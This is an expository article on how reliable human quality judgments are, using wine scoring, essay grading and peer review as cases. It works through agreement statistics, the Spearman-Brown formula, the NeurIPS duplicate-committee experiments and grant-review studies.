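# Reliability of Human Quality Judgments in Peer Review, Essay Grading and Wine Competitions

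## What does it mean for judgments of quality to be reliable?

The reliability of a judgment is the extent to which repeating the judging would give the same result. Scientific conferences, examination boards and wine competitions all depend on reliability because they use the opinions of a few qualified people to accept papers, assign grades or award medals. In all three settings, researchers have had two or more people judge the same item independently and have found a good deal of disagreement. The term "reliability" doesn't specify who repeats the judging, which considerably affects the measured reliability.

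Suppose two judges taste a wine blind and score it out of 100. Judge A gives it 88 and judge B gives it 82. Later that day, the organisers serve judge A the same wine again without saying so, and A gives it 85. Consensus is agreement between different judges of the same item, and here A and B differ by six points. Self-consistency is a judge's agreement with his or her own earlier score, and A's two scores differ by three points. Two scores for a single wine could be close by chance, so researchers collect scores for many items and usually report both consensus and self-consistency as correlations. Reliability is then the share of the variation in scores that would reappear if the judging were repeated. It is normally lower when a different judge repeats the scoring than when the same judge does.

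Raters can agree with themselves much more than they agree with each other. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, participants rated photographs of faces twice. When they rated unfamiliar faces on gender, a participant's two ratings correlated at 0.87 on average, and different participants' ratings at 0.79. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, so participants held fairly stable opinions about which faces looked dominant but only partly shared them.

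The second score has to be blind because a judge who remembers the first may repeat it, which would make the judge look more self-consistent than they are. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* reports a test of this using repeated beauty ratings of stock images, in which memory contributed little.

### The parts of a score

A simple model ties consensus and self-consistency together. It treats a score as the average for all items and judges, plus four departures from that average:

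score = average + shared quality + leniency + personal taste + occasion noise

Shared quality is the part on which judges agree on average, which may differ from the item's true merit. If every marker favours long essays, length becomes part of shared quality. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2014, point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that two committees that chose papers by counting references would agree with each other and still be wrong.

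Leniency is a judge's tendency to score everything higher or lower than other judges do. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* gives the example of one person who rates three images 1, 2 and 3 and another who rates them 5, 6 and 7. They rank the images in the same order and differ only in leniency.

Personal taste is a judge's lasting preference that other judges do not share, such as a liking for heavily oaked white wines. Occasion noise is anything that makes a judge score the same item differently at another time, such as tiredness, mood or the wine tasted just before.

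Suppose the average wine in the competition scores 80, and this one has a shared quality of +6. Judge A is lenient by 2 points, likes this style of wine 1 point more than other judges do, and scores it 1 point low at the first tasting because of occasion noise, so A gives the wine 88. Judge B is severe by 3 points, likes the style 2 points less than other judges do, and scores it 1 point high that day, so B gives it 82. At the second tasting, only the occasion noise in A's score changes, from −1 to −4, so A gives the wine 85.

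In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony call leniency "level noise" and the effect of personal taste an "idiosyncratic response." They count both, along with occasion noise, as noise, which they define as unwanted variability in professional judgments. Their leading example is medical diagnosis, where two doctors who disagree cannot both be right. With wine, and to some extent research papers, it is less obvious that a difference of taste is an error. Averaging one judge's repeated scores for a wine removes occasion noise but not the effect of that judge's taste. If many judges score the wine, their differences in taste cancel out in the average, but judges with unusual preferences will still disagree with the result.

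The model becomes measurable if the four parts vary independently of one another, because their variances then add up. (The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean.) Let shared quality have a variance of 4, leniency 1, personal taste 2 and occasion noise 2. When two judges score the same set of wines, leniency moves all of a judge's scores by the same amount and has no effect on the correlation. That leaves a total of 8 for each judge, and

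- consensus = 4/8 = 0.50
- self-consistency = (4 + 2)/8 = 0.75

Personal taste accounts for 0.75 − 0.50, or a quarter of the variation, and occasion noise accounts for 1 − 0.75, also a quarter. By the same calculation, the variation in the dominance ratings is about 37 per cent shared, 25 per cent personal taste and 38 per cent occasion noise.

Separating a judge's stable opinions from their inconsistency requires the same judge to score the same items at least twice. Conference reviewers score each paper once, so the model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to the 2014 reviews has only three parts, with variances of 1.28 for what reviewers share, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for everything else. They describe the last part as subjective opinion, but it must also include inconsistency in how the same reviewer would score the same paper from one week to the next.

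### Measures of agreement

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If one person rates three images 1, 2 and 3 and another rates them 5, 6 and 7, their ratings correlate perfectly, at 1, even though they differ by four points on every image. Correlation is therefore suitable when only the ranking matters, but it doesn't capture the disadvantage to a student whose essay is graded by the more severe of two markers.

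An intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* uses a version that measures absolute agreement, so differences in leniency count as disagreement. For the two people above, the variance between images is 1 and the variance between the raters' averages is 8, which gives an ICC of 1/9, or 0.11. In the wine example it is 4/9, or 0.44, a little below the correlation of 0.50. An ICC can measure the reliability of one rater or of an average of several. *SCRIBE* (2026), which reports on human ratings, defines ICC(1,1) as the expected correlation between two single raters and ICC(1,n) as the expected correlation between the averages of two groups of n raters. ICC(1,n) is always larger than ICC(1,1) when raters agree at all.

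Essay markers give ordered grades, and the usual measure for these is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It sets the squared gaps between two markers' grades against the squared gaps that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose marker A gives four essays the grades 1, 2, 3 and 4, and marker B gives them 1, 2, 4 and 3. The average squared gap is 0.5. The average expected by chance, found by pairing each of A's grades with each of B's, is 2.5, so QWK is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.8. If B gives 4, 2, 3 and 1 instead, the markers still agree exactly on two of the four essays, but the average squared gap rises to 4.5 and QWK drops to −0.8, because a gap of three grades counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

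QWK also falls when one marker is more generous than the other or spreads the grades more widely. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) approximates QWK as the correlation between the two markers' grades multiplied by a factor that equals 1 only if their grades have the same mean and spread. If the correlation is 0.8, each marker's grades have a standard deviation of one grade, and one marker is a full grade more generous on average, the factor is 2/3 and QWK is about 0.53.

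Conferences and medal competitions end in decisions, and two rates measure how often two panels' decisions differ. Suppose two panels each accept 20 of the same 100 papers, and 10 papers are on both lists. Each panel has then accepted 10 papers that the other rejected. The disagreement rate is the share of all items on which the panels reach opposite decisions, here 20 out of 100, or 20 per cent. The flip rate is the share of one panel's acceptances that the other would reject, here 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent. The two rates describe the same decisions but give very different impressions of the judging.

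Neither rate means much unless it is compared with what chance alone would produce. Two panels that each accept a share *a* of the items at random will disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them. For an acceptance rate of 22.7 per cent, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that random panels would disagree on 35.1 per cent of papers. The real committees they studied at NeurIPS in 2021 disagreed on 23.0 per cent. Random panels would therefore agree on about 65 per cent of papers, and their flip rate would be 77.3 per cent, because the second panel would reject that share of papers regardless of which ones the first accepted. Raw agreement overstates reliability most when acceptance is rare. At an acceptance rate of 3 per cent, two random panels agree on 94 per cent of items because both reject nearly every item.

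Correlations can mislead because they depend on the items as well as the judges. In the wine example, shared quality had a variance of 4, and taste and occasion noise together had another 4. If the same judges score only a shortlist whose quality has a variance of 1, consensus falls from 0.50 to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20, even though they are just as careful. Statisticians call this restriction of range. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports the reverse effect, with a more diverse set of faces raising the shared part of the variation.

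Ratings of recorded speech show a similar pattern. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, analysed 2,500 clips with five quality ratings each. The estimates imply that a second, independent set of ratings would correlate with the first at about 0.91 over all the clips and about 0.67 over the clean clips alone, though at 0.94 over clips that had passed through a bandpass filter. The correlation is probably lower for clean clips because they vary less in quality, but it would also drop if raters were less sure of themselves on those clips. A low correlation among finalists is therefore weak evidence that the final had poor judges.

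### Averaging several judges

Personal taste and occasion noise differ from judge to judge, so they partly cancel when several scores go into an average. With *k* independent judges, the average keeps the whole variance of shared quality and only 1/*k* of the variance of taste and noise. Three wine judges bring the latter down from 4 to 4/3, and the reliability of their average is 4/(4 + 4/3) = 0.75. Charles Spearman and William Brown published the general rule separately in 1910. If *r* is the correlation between two single judges, then

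reliability of the average of *k* judges = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For *r* = 0.5 and three judges, this is 1.5/2, again 0.75. The averages from two separate panels of three would correlate at that level.

Each added judge improves reliability less than the one before. With *r* = 0.5, a panel needs nine judges to reach a reliability of 0.9, and with *r* = 0.2 it needs 36. But enough judges can bring an average to almost any reliability, so a highly reliable average is weak evidence that the individual judges are reliable. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) draws on 80 raters who scored 140 samples of second-language speech. For fluency, the average of all 80 had a reliability of 0.979, but the formula implies a reliability of 0.371 for a single rater.

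Repeated scores from a single judge follow the same rule, with self-consistency in place of consensus, but their average converges on that judge's own opinion. If judges A and B each tasted every wine an unlimited number of times, their averages would be free of occasion noise but would still correlate at only 4/6, or 0.67, because the judges' tastes differ.

### The limit on prediction

The same model implies a limit on how well a person or machine can predict a judge's scores. Suppose a predictor's output is exactly the shared quality of each wine. Its predictions and judge A's scores have only shared quality in common, so their covariance, the amount by which they vary together, equals the variance of shared quality, which is 4. Their correlation is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, √4 for the predictions and √8 for the scores, which gives 4/(√4 × √8)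 = 0.71. In general, this correlation is the square root of *r*.

So even a perfect predictor of shared quality would agree far from perfectly with one judge. It would still do better than a second judge, who would reach only 0.50, because both judges' scores include individual taste and noise, while the predictor's include neither. Uto concludes that the agreement between two human markers, which researchers have often used as a ceiling for automatic graders, is too low for that purpose. The limit on a predictor's agreement with the average of several judges is the square root of that average's reliability.

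| Correlation between two judges | Reliability, average of 3 | Reliability, average of 10 | Limit on prediction, 1 judge | Limit on prediction, average of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

When judges agree little, the number of judges behind each score matters a great deal. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which concerns ratings of how safe places look to pedestrians, estimates the limit at 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

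Tests have supported the square-root rule. Uto simulated 1,000 essays on a scale from 0 to 10, scored by two raters whose errors had a standard deviation of 2 points. The true scores agreed with the two-rater average at a QWK of 0.890, close to the formula's limit of 0.901, while the raters agreed with each other at only 0.683. Cumlin tested the rule on real ratings. Under the rule, the square of the limit should equal the correlation between two independent rounds of rating, so Cumlin split the raters of four collections into halves and compared the predicted and actual correlations. These were 0.798 and 0.801 for one set of speech clips, 0.734 and 0.728 for films, and 0.499 and 0.502 for music. They were further apart for a second speech collection, at 0.258 and 0.297.

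A predictor can beat the square root of *r* if it learns the particular judge's taste. Its limit is then the square root of that judge's self-consistency, which in the wine example is √0.75, or 0.87. Inconsistency in the predictor lowers the limit. For models whose predictions change from one training run to the next, *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) multiplies the human reliability by the model's own before taking the square root. If the judge's reliability is 0.5 and the model's is 0.8, the limit is 0.63.

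Preference learning trains an AI system on human judgments of which of two outputs is better. It often uses a reward model, which learns from these judgments to score the quality of any output. The judgments used to train and test the reward model reflect the judges' individual taste and occasion noise as well as shared quality. Even a reward model that captured shared quality exactly would therefore have a maximum accuracy, below 100%, in predicting which of two outputs a new judge would prefer.

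Both formulas assume that the judges come from one pool and are equally good. This assumption probably failed for the speech raters. The formula predicts that a single rater should correlate with the consensus at about 0.60, and the measured figure was 0.62, but the median rater reached 0.73, so some raters were probably much worse than the rest. The formulas also assume that taste and noise are unrelated to the item's shared quality. Leniency cancels out only if the same judges score every item. At a conference, where each paper has its own reviewers, leniency adds error unless the organisers correct for it. Including that error in the wine example would change the starting value from 4/8 to 4/9.

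Independence between judges is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Uto warns that if raters are biased in the same direction, averaging does not remove the bias, and the true limit may be lower than the formula gives. The 2014 conference data may contain an example. The variances that Cortes and Lawrence fitted imply a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviewers, which they regard as consistent with the 0.55 they measured between two committees. But each committee's score was an average, usually of three or more reviewers, and for such averages the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of about 0.75. Reviewers of the same paper discuss it with one another, and any opinion they pick up this way looks like shared quality until their scores are compared with those of a second committee that took no part in the discussion.

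## Would a second committee accept the same papers?

NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Committees that picked papers at random would have rejected about three-quarters of each other's choices.

### The two experiments

In 2014 the conference, then called NIPS, received 1,678 submissions. Its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, chose 170 at random and split the programme committee into two halves, each of which would review all 170. Lawrence (2024), in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, explains that they assigned reviewers to the halves at random but placed some area chairs by hand, so that each half had experts in every field. Area chairs are senior members who oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers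 and recommend which to accept. Each half then followed the usual process, in which reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10, authors replied, reviewers discussed the papers and the chairs decided. Four papers dropped out before the process ended.

The 2021 conference was more than five times as large, with 9,122 submissions. Beygelzimer and colleagues, who chaired its programme, assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to each duplicated paper, then split them at random between two copies, so each duplicated paper had its own pair of committees. The two area chairs reported to different senior area chairs, and anyone who later joined in reviewing one copy could not see the other.

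The experiments also differed in who knew about the duplication. In 2014 the area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but the reviewers did not. Lawrence acknowledges in *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* that the chairs may have favoured those papers slightly. The 2021 organisers kept the experiment secret from both reviewers and chairs, and told the authors just before sending their two sets of reviews. In both years the conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw.

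| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated papers | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Split | 43 | 203 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement rate of random committees | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Flip rate | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Flip rate of random committees | 75.0% | 77.3% |

The random figures for 2014 assume that each committee accepts a quarter of the papers at random. Two such committees would have about 10 acceptances in common, and the real committees had 22.

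Before reviewing began in 2014, Cortes forecast a disagreement rate of 25 per cent and Lawrence 20 per cent, so the result was close to what the organisers expected. The flip rate surprised people more. Eric Price, a computer scientist who attended the conference, found that most people he talked to had expected about 30 per cent.

The 2014 figures are rough because they come from only 166 papers. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the disagreement rate of 19.2 to 32.6 per cent in 2014 and 20.2 to 25.8 per cent in 2021. The flip rate is harder to estimate because it depends only on papers that at least one committee accepted, of which there were just 65 in 2014. *NIPS Experiment Analysis* (Lawrence, 2015) estimated that a rerun of the conference would keep between 38 and 64 per cent of its accepted papers. Random selection would keep about 25 per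 cent, so chance alone explains the result poorly. For 2021, Huang estimates that a rerun would keep between 43.2 and 55.2 per cent.

The disagreement rate was lower in 2021 partly because of how the organisers counted. Their 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and they count these as agreement. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues note in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* that authors most often withdrew because both copies were heading for rejection. Huang leaves the withdrawn papers out, which raises the disagreement rate to 26.6 per cent (203 of 764 papers). The 2014 figure already excludes papers without two final decisions. Once the withdrawn 2021 papers are left out, the committees' average acceptance rate is 26.2 per cent in both years, so the fairer comparison is 25.9 per cent in 2014 against 26.6 per cent in 2021. The two rates are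 almost the same. Leaving out the withdrawn papers does not change the flip rate.

In 2021, authors also did not always defend the two copies equally. The organisers had asked them to answer each set of reviews independently, but some said they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with higher scores. For 50 papers, the authors commented on the higher-scoring copy alone. Committees were presumably more likely to reject an undefended copy, which could turn two acceptances into a split. But the conference accepted only 2 of those 50 papers, so they can explain at most a few of the 203 splits. Smaller differences in effort are harder to count. The committees accepted 22.7 per cent of the duplicated copies, compared with 25.8 per cent of papers outside the experiment, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that the authors' behaviour may be the reason.

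Published accounts of the 2014 experiment give different flip rates for the same decisions. Price calculated 57 per cent, with a range of 40 to 75 per cent. Price assumed that each committee accepted its target of 22.5 per cent, or 37 or 38 papers. The committees actually accepted 43 and 44, and with more acceptances, the same 43 disagreements give a lower flip rate. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who called the flip rate "arbitrariness", put it at about 60 per cent in Communications of the ACM.

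Huang points out that the figure of 50.6 per cent also causes confusion. In some accounts of 2014 it is the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted (44 of 87), whereas in the 2021 report it is the share that the other committee rejected (203 of 401). Confusing the two shares does little harm when both are close to a half, but they differ more when a conference accepts many more or many fewer papers.

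### Stricter and looser conferences

The 2021 area chairs could mark an accepted poster as one they wouldn't mind rejecting, or a rejected paper as one they could accept. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to estimate how often the committees would have disagreed if the conference had been stricter or more generous. For the strictest case, they counted only the papers a committee had chosen for a talk (an "oral") or a short "spotlight" presentation. Most accepted papers get only a poster.

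| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement rate (random) | Flip rate (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% (5.9%) | 88.9% (96.9%) |
| All except borderline posters | 16.0% | 20.3% (26.9%) | 63.2% (84.0%) |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% (35.1%) | 50.6% (77.3%) |
| Borderline rejections added | 34.4% | 29.4% (45.1%) | 42.7% (65.6%) |

A stricter conference has a lower disagreement rate and a higher flip rate. Exactly one of the two committees accepts each split paper, so the flip rate equals the disagreement rate divided by twice the acceptance rate. For instance, if the acceptance rate is 16.0 per cent and the disagreement rate is 20.3 per cent, the flip rate is 20.3/32.0, or about 63 per cent.

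Lawrence explains in *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* why even slight inconsistency produces a high flip rate at a selective conference. When a conference accepts few papers, most submissions should be rejected, so it has many more chances to accept a paper wrongly than to reject one wrongly. Quality also varies continuously, and the cut-off often falls in the range where papers are most concentrated. Langford describes the extreme case, in which a conference that accepted only one paper would almost certainly choose a different one the second time.

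Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since even committees choosing at random would reject a larger share of each other's accepted papers if they accepted fewer. But stricter committees would also have improved less on chance. The actual decisions produced 35 per cent fewer disagreements than chance, and accepting the borderline rejections too would have left that figure unchanged. Rejecting the borderline posters would have reduced it to 25 per cent, and accepting only orals and spotlights would have reduced it to 8 per cent.

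The committees were least consistent in choosing orals and spotlights. One set of committees picked 29 of the duplicated papers and the other set picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Random selection would have produced an overlap of about one. Being chosen for an oral or spotlight also made a paper little safer from rejection. The other committee rejected 26 of the 54 selections (48 per cent), compared with 177 of 347 ordinary posters (51 per cent). However, all six papers chosen for orals received at least a poster from the other committee.

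Beygelzimer and colleagues note that chairs base these selections on both the reviewers' scores and whether a paper will interest a broad audience, which may be more subjective. With so few papers the percentages are imprecise, but they give little reason to think that a second committee would accept a spotlight paper more often than a poster. Committees agreed just as little about which papers needed an ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with 3 in common.

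### Borderline papers

Two committees with similar opinions of a paper can still reach different decisions if one places it just above the cut-off and the other just below. To allow for this, Beygelzimer and colleagues recounted the 2021 decisions. They treated a split as agreement if the accepting chair had marked the paper as a poster that could be rejected, or if the rejecting chair had marked it as one that could be accepted and the other committee considered it no more than a poster. The disagreement rate fell from 23.0 to 16.0 per cent.

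They also showed the chairs of split papers what the other committee had written and asked for their reaction. In 48 per cent of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45 per cent, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 per cent, the chair thought the other committee was right. The answers covered 99 of the 203 split papers, and chairs from both committees replied for only 18. The chairs who answered may also have been the more diligent ones.

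Random committees would also disagree less often under the recount, so the recounted disagreement rate of 16.0 per cent should not be compared with the 35.1 per cent expected by chance. The acceptance rates in the table imply that chairs firmly accepted 16.0 per cent of papers and firmly rejected 65.6 per cent. If two committees applied these labels at random, one would firmly accept and the other firmly reject 2 × 0.160 × 0.656, or 21 per cent, of papers. Some firm acceptances would also clash with borderline rejections, which could raise the total to about 25 per cent. The real committees therefore disagreed 24 to 35 per cent less often than random ones, which is no better than the 35 per cent reduction in the original count. Many of the disagreements were mild, but allowing for that does not make the committees look any better at telling good papers from bad.

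On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. In other cases, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The conference rejected only four of the split papers for a fatal flaw, so missed flaws of that kind probably explain only a small share of the disagreements.

In Price's simple model of the 2014 decisions, both committees reject the same half of the submissions and toss a coin for each of the rest. For 166 papers, the model predicts about 21 accepted by both committees, 104 rejected by both and 41 or 42 split. The actual numbers were 22, 101 and 43.

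The model could be wrong despite its close fit. Price thought that some very good papers must have a better than even chance of acceptance. He calculated that the result was also consistent with a conference that is certain to accept 6 per cent of submissions, is certain to reject 25 per cent and leaves the rest to chance. Jacob Abernethy suggested another model, in which every paper has a true score and each review adds random error to it. This model fitted the decisions if the standard deviation of the error was between one and four times that of the true scores, which would put a single reviewer's reliability anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.50. The reviewers' scores can narrow this range much more than counts of decisions on 166 papers can.

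### The calibration model

Reviewers use a ten-point scale differently, and since at least 2002 the conference has used statistical models to correct for it. Area chairs saw both the original scores and the corrected ones. *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014) describes the model that Cortes and Lawrence used, which is close to one that their predecessors had developed the year before. It treats the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

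score = *f*(paper *i*) + *b*(reviewer *j*) + *e*(paper *i*, reviewer *j*)

Here *f* is shared quality (Lawrence's "objective quality"), *b* is leniency and *e* is everything else (Lawrence's "subjective quality").

About four reviews per reviewer are too few to estimate every part separately for each paper and reviewer. The model instead assumes that each part is normally distributed and estimates only the overall mean and three variances. It can separate the variances because two scores for the same paper share only *f*, and two scores by the same reviewer share only *b*. If scores for the same paper tend to be close together, the estimated variance of *f* rises.

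Lawrence fitted three variances to the 2014 reviews, 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for reviewer leniency and 1.27 for subjective opinion. Correcting for leniency removes the 0.24, so shared quality makes up 1.28 of the remaining 2.55, or 50 per cent. The claim that half of a calibrated review score is subjective comes from this calculation.

During the conference, the organisers used the model to estimate each paper's probability of acceptance. They drew 1,000 sets of plausible scores from it, ranked the papers in each set and counted how often each paper made the cut. Papers with a probability between 10 and 90 per cent formed a grey area, and the chairs spent most of their final discussions on these.

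Lawrence later used the half-and-half split to simulate a conference with 100,000 papers and two committees. Each paper has an objective score that both committees share, and each reviewer adds a subjective score of equal variance. Each committee ranks the papers by average score and accepts the top ones. The simulation covers one to six reviewers per paper and acceptance rates from 5 to 100 per cent.

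### Testing the model against the second committee

The duplicated papers provide a check on the model, because the two committees never spoke to each other. The slides for Lawrence's 2024 talk state that the duplicate experiment "backs this up with roughly 50% correlation". The committees' average scores did correlate at 0.544 before calibration and 0.546 after it. But the model's 0.50 applies to two single reviewers. For averages of three reviewers, the predicted correlation is

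1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

The same calculation gives 0.72 for uncalibrated scores, which still include reviewers' leniency. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.546 over 166 papers runs from about 0.43 to 0.64, so sampling error is unlikely to explain why the calculated values are higher than the measured ones. The model therefore substantially overestimates how well two committees agree.

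This also affects which papers the committees accept. If both committees' average scores follow a normal distribution and each committee accepts the top 23 per cent, the cut-off is 0.74 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between the committees' averages is *R* and the first committee's average for a paper is *x* standard deviations above the mean, the second committee's average has an expected value of *Rx* and a variance of 1 − *R*², also measured in standardised units.

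A paper that the first committee places 1.5 standard deviations above the mean is well above the cut-off for acceptance. If *R* is 0.75, the second committee's average for that paper has an expected value of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 0.66, so the paper has a 72 per cent chance of being accepted again. If *R* is 0.55, the expected value is 0.83, the standard deviation is 0.84 and the chance is 54 per cent. Averaging these chances over all the papers that the first committee accepted gives the share that the second would also accept.

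| Correlation between committee averages | Accepted papers kept | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.50 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.55 | 49% | 51% |
| 0.75 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.90 | 76% | 24% |

The observed correlation of about 0.55 gives a flip rate close to the experiment's, while the model's 0.75 gives one that is too low. The duplicated papers were accepted at a rate of 26.2 per cent rather than 23. At that rate, the second committee would keep about 52 per cent of the first's choices if the correlation were 0.55 and 64 per cent if it were 0.75. The observed share was 50.6 per cent. Lawrence's range extends to 64 per cent, so the decisions alone do not quite rule out 0.75, and the scores are stronger evidence. The flip rate is a demanding test, since even two committees whose scores correlated at 0.90 would reject about a quarter of each other's choices (last row of the table).

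The 2021 results fit the same calculation. Beygelzimer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.586 between the committees' final average scores, and Huang gives a confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.63. At the 2021 acceptance rate, this correlation predicts that a second committee would keep about 51 per cent of the accepted papers, close to the 49.4 per cent that the real committees kept. It also predicts that the committees would choose about seven of the same papers for orals and spotlights, but they shared only three. The difference could be luck, but we would also expect it if chairs chose these papers partly for reasons that the scores do not capture.

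The Spearman-Brown formula can also work backwards, from the reliability of an average to that of a single reviewer. If *R* is the correlation between averages of *k* reviewers, then

reliability of one reviewer = *R* / (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

The number of reviewers per paper in 2021 is slightly uncertain. Nearly every paper had at least three reviews when authors first saw their reviews, and Huang found an average of 3.88 in a public collection of the 2021 reviews, though it is unclear how the papers in it were chosen. The correlation of 0.586 implies a single-reviewer reliability of 0.26 with four reviewers per paper, or 0.32 with three. The 2014 correlation implies 0.29 with three reviewers. Shared quality therefore accounts for about a quarter to a third of the variation in a single reviewer's scores, compared with half in the calibration model.

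This estimate doesn't show whether the shared part reflects merit. Lawrence found very little correlation between the scores of papers accepted in 2014 and their later citations.

Discussion within each committee may explain why the model overestimates agreement, because opinions that reviewers pick up from one another look like shared quality. Lawrence fitted the model to reviews dated 6 September 2014, after reviewers had discussed the papers for weeks and the chairs had made preliminary decisions.

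The 2021 scores are consistent with this explanation. The correlation between the two committees was 0.575 before the discussions and 0.586 after them, so discussion within each committee barely increased agreement between them. Huang found a similar overestimate with a different model, fitted to post-discussion scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The model predicts a correlation of 0.67 between committees of four, well above the 0.586 at NeurIPS.

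Discussion may not account for the whole gap. To make a true reliability of 0.29 look like 0.50, discussion would have to reduce the standard deviation of scores within a committee by about a quarter, assuming reviewers move towards their own committee's average. Huang cites measurements from ICLR in which disagreement between reviewers fell by only 9 to 10 per cent after the authors replied. If the effect at NeurIPS in 2014 was that small, something else must have made reviewers of the same copy agree, such as reading the same author reply or answering to the same area chair. Fitting the calibration model to the scores reviewers entered before any discussion would show how much of the gap remains.

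Whatever the cause, a committee's three reviewers provided much less information than the model implies. Their average score agreed with the other committee's about as well as the model predicts for 1.2 independent reviewers. With a single-reviewer reliability between 0.26 and 0.32, a committee would need roughly six to nine independent reviewers per paper to reach the correlation of 0.75 that the model predicts for three. Even then, a second committee of the same size would reject more than a third of the papers the first accepted.

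## Is peer review as noisy elsewhere, and is it getting worse?

A single reviewer is about as reliable at the journals and grant agencies that researchers have studied as at NeurIPS, where reliability was roughly 0.26 to 0.32. In 2010 Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel combined 48 studies of journal peer review, covering 19,443 manuscripts, and found an average intraclass correlation of 0.34. Some of the studies instead used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, and its average was 0.17. Larger studies tended to report lower agreement, so these averages may be slightly too high.

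### Reviewing grant proposals a second time

Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon tested grant review in 1981, more than three decades before the first NeurIPS experiment. They took 150 proposals on which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently decided, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of them. New reviewers, usually three or four per proposal, rated them by post. In *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, Harnad (1985) reports correlations of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62 for the three fields between the original and new reviewers' average ratings.

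Cole and colleagues ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by each set of ratings. They counted a proposal as a reversal if it was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. A quarter of the proposals were reversals, and they concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the merits of the proposal and its applicant, and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

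Harnad objects that nobody made a second funding decision. NSF programme directors also read the reviewers' comments, and they choose from a full pool of proposals rather than from equal numbers of strong and weak ones. Harnad adds that the reversals contain no information beyond the correlations. The arithmetic supports this. If two sets of averages follow a normal distribution and correlate at *R*, the share of proposals that change halves is

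1/2 − arcsin(*R*)/π

For the three NSF correlations this gives 27 to 30 per cent, close to the quarter that Cole and colleagues counted.

The NSF flip rate was therefore about 25 per cent, half the rate at NeurIPS, but most of the difference comes from their different acceptance rates. Two NeurIPS committees with the 2021 correlation of 0.586 would reject only about 30 per cent of each other's choices if each accepted half of the papers. The NSF correlations imply a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.28 to 0.37, similar to or slightly above the NeurIPS figure.

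### When all the applications are strong

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reported a much more pessimistic result. It replicated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. It found no agreement about quality and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), one of the researchers said that individual reviewers were consistent but differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported that discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them.

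All 25 applications had won NIH funding, either on first submission or after one revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, therefore examined a random sample of 2,076 applications from the full range that the NIH receives. Reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. They found almost the same values, 0.37 and 0.64, for 72 applications reviewed through the American Institute of Biological Sciences. In both sets, the reliability estimate fell to zero when they removed about 30 per cent or more of the applications, starting with the worst-scoring.

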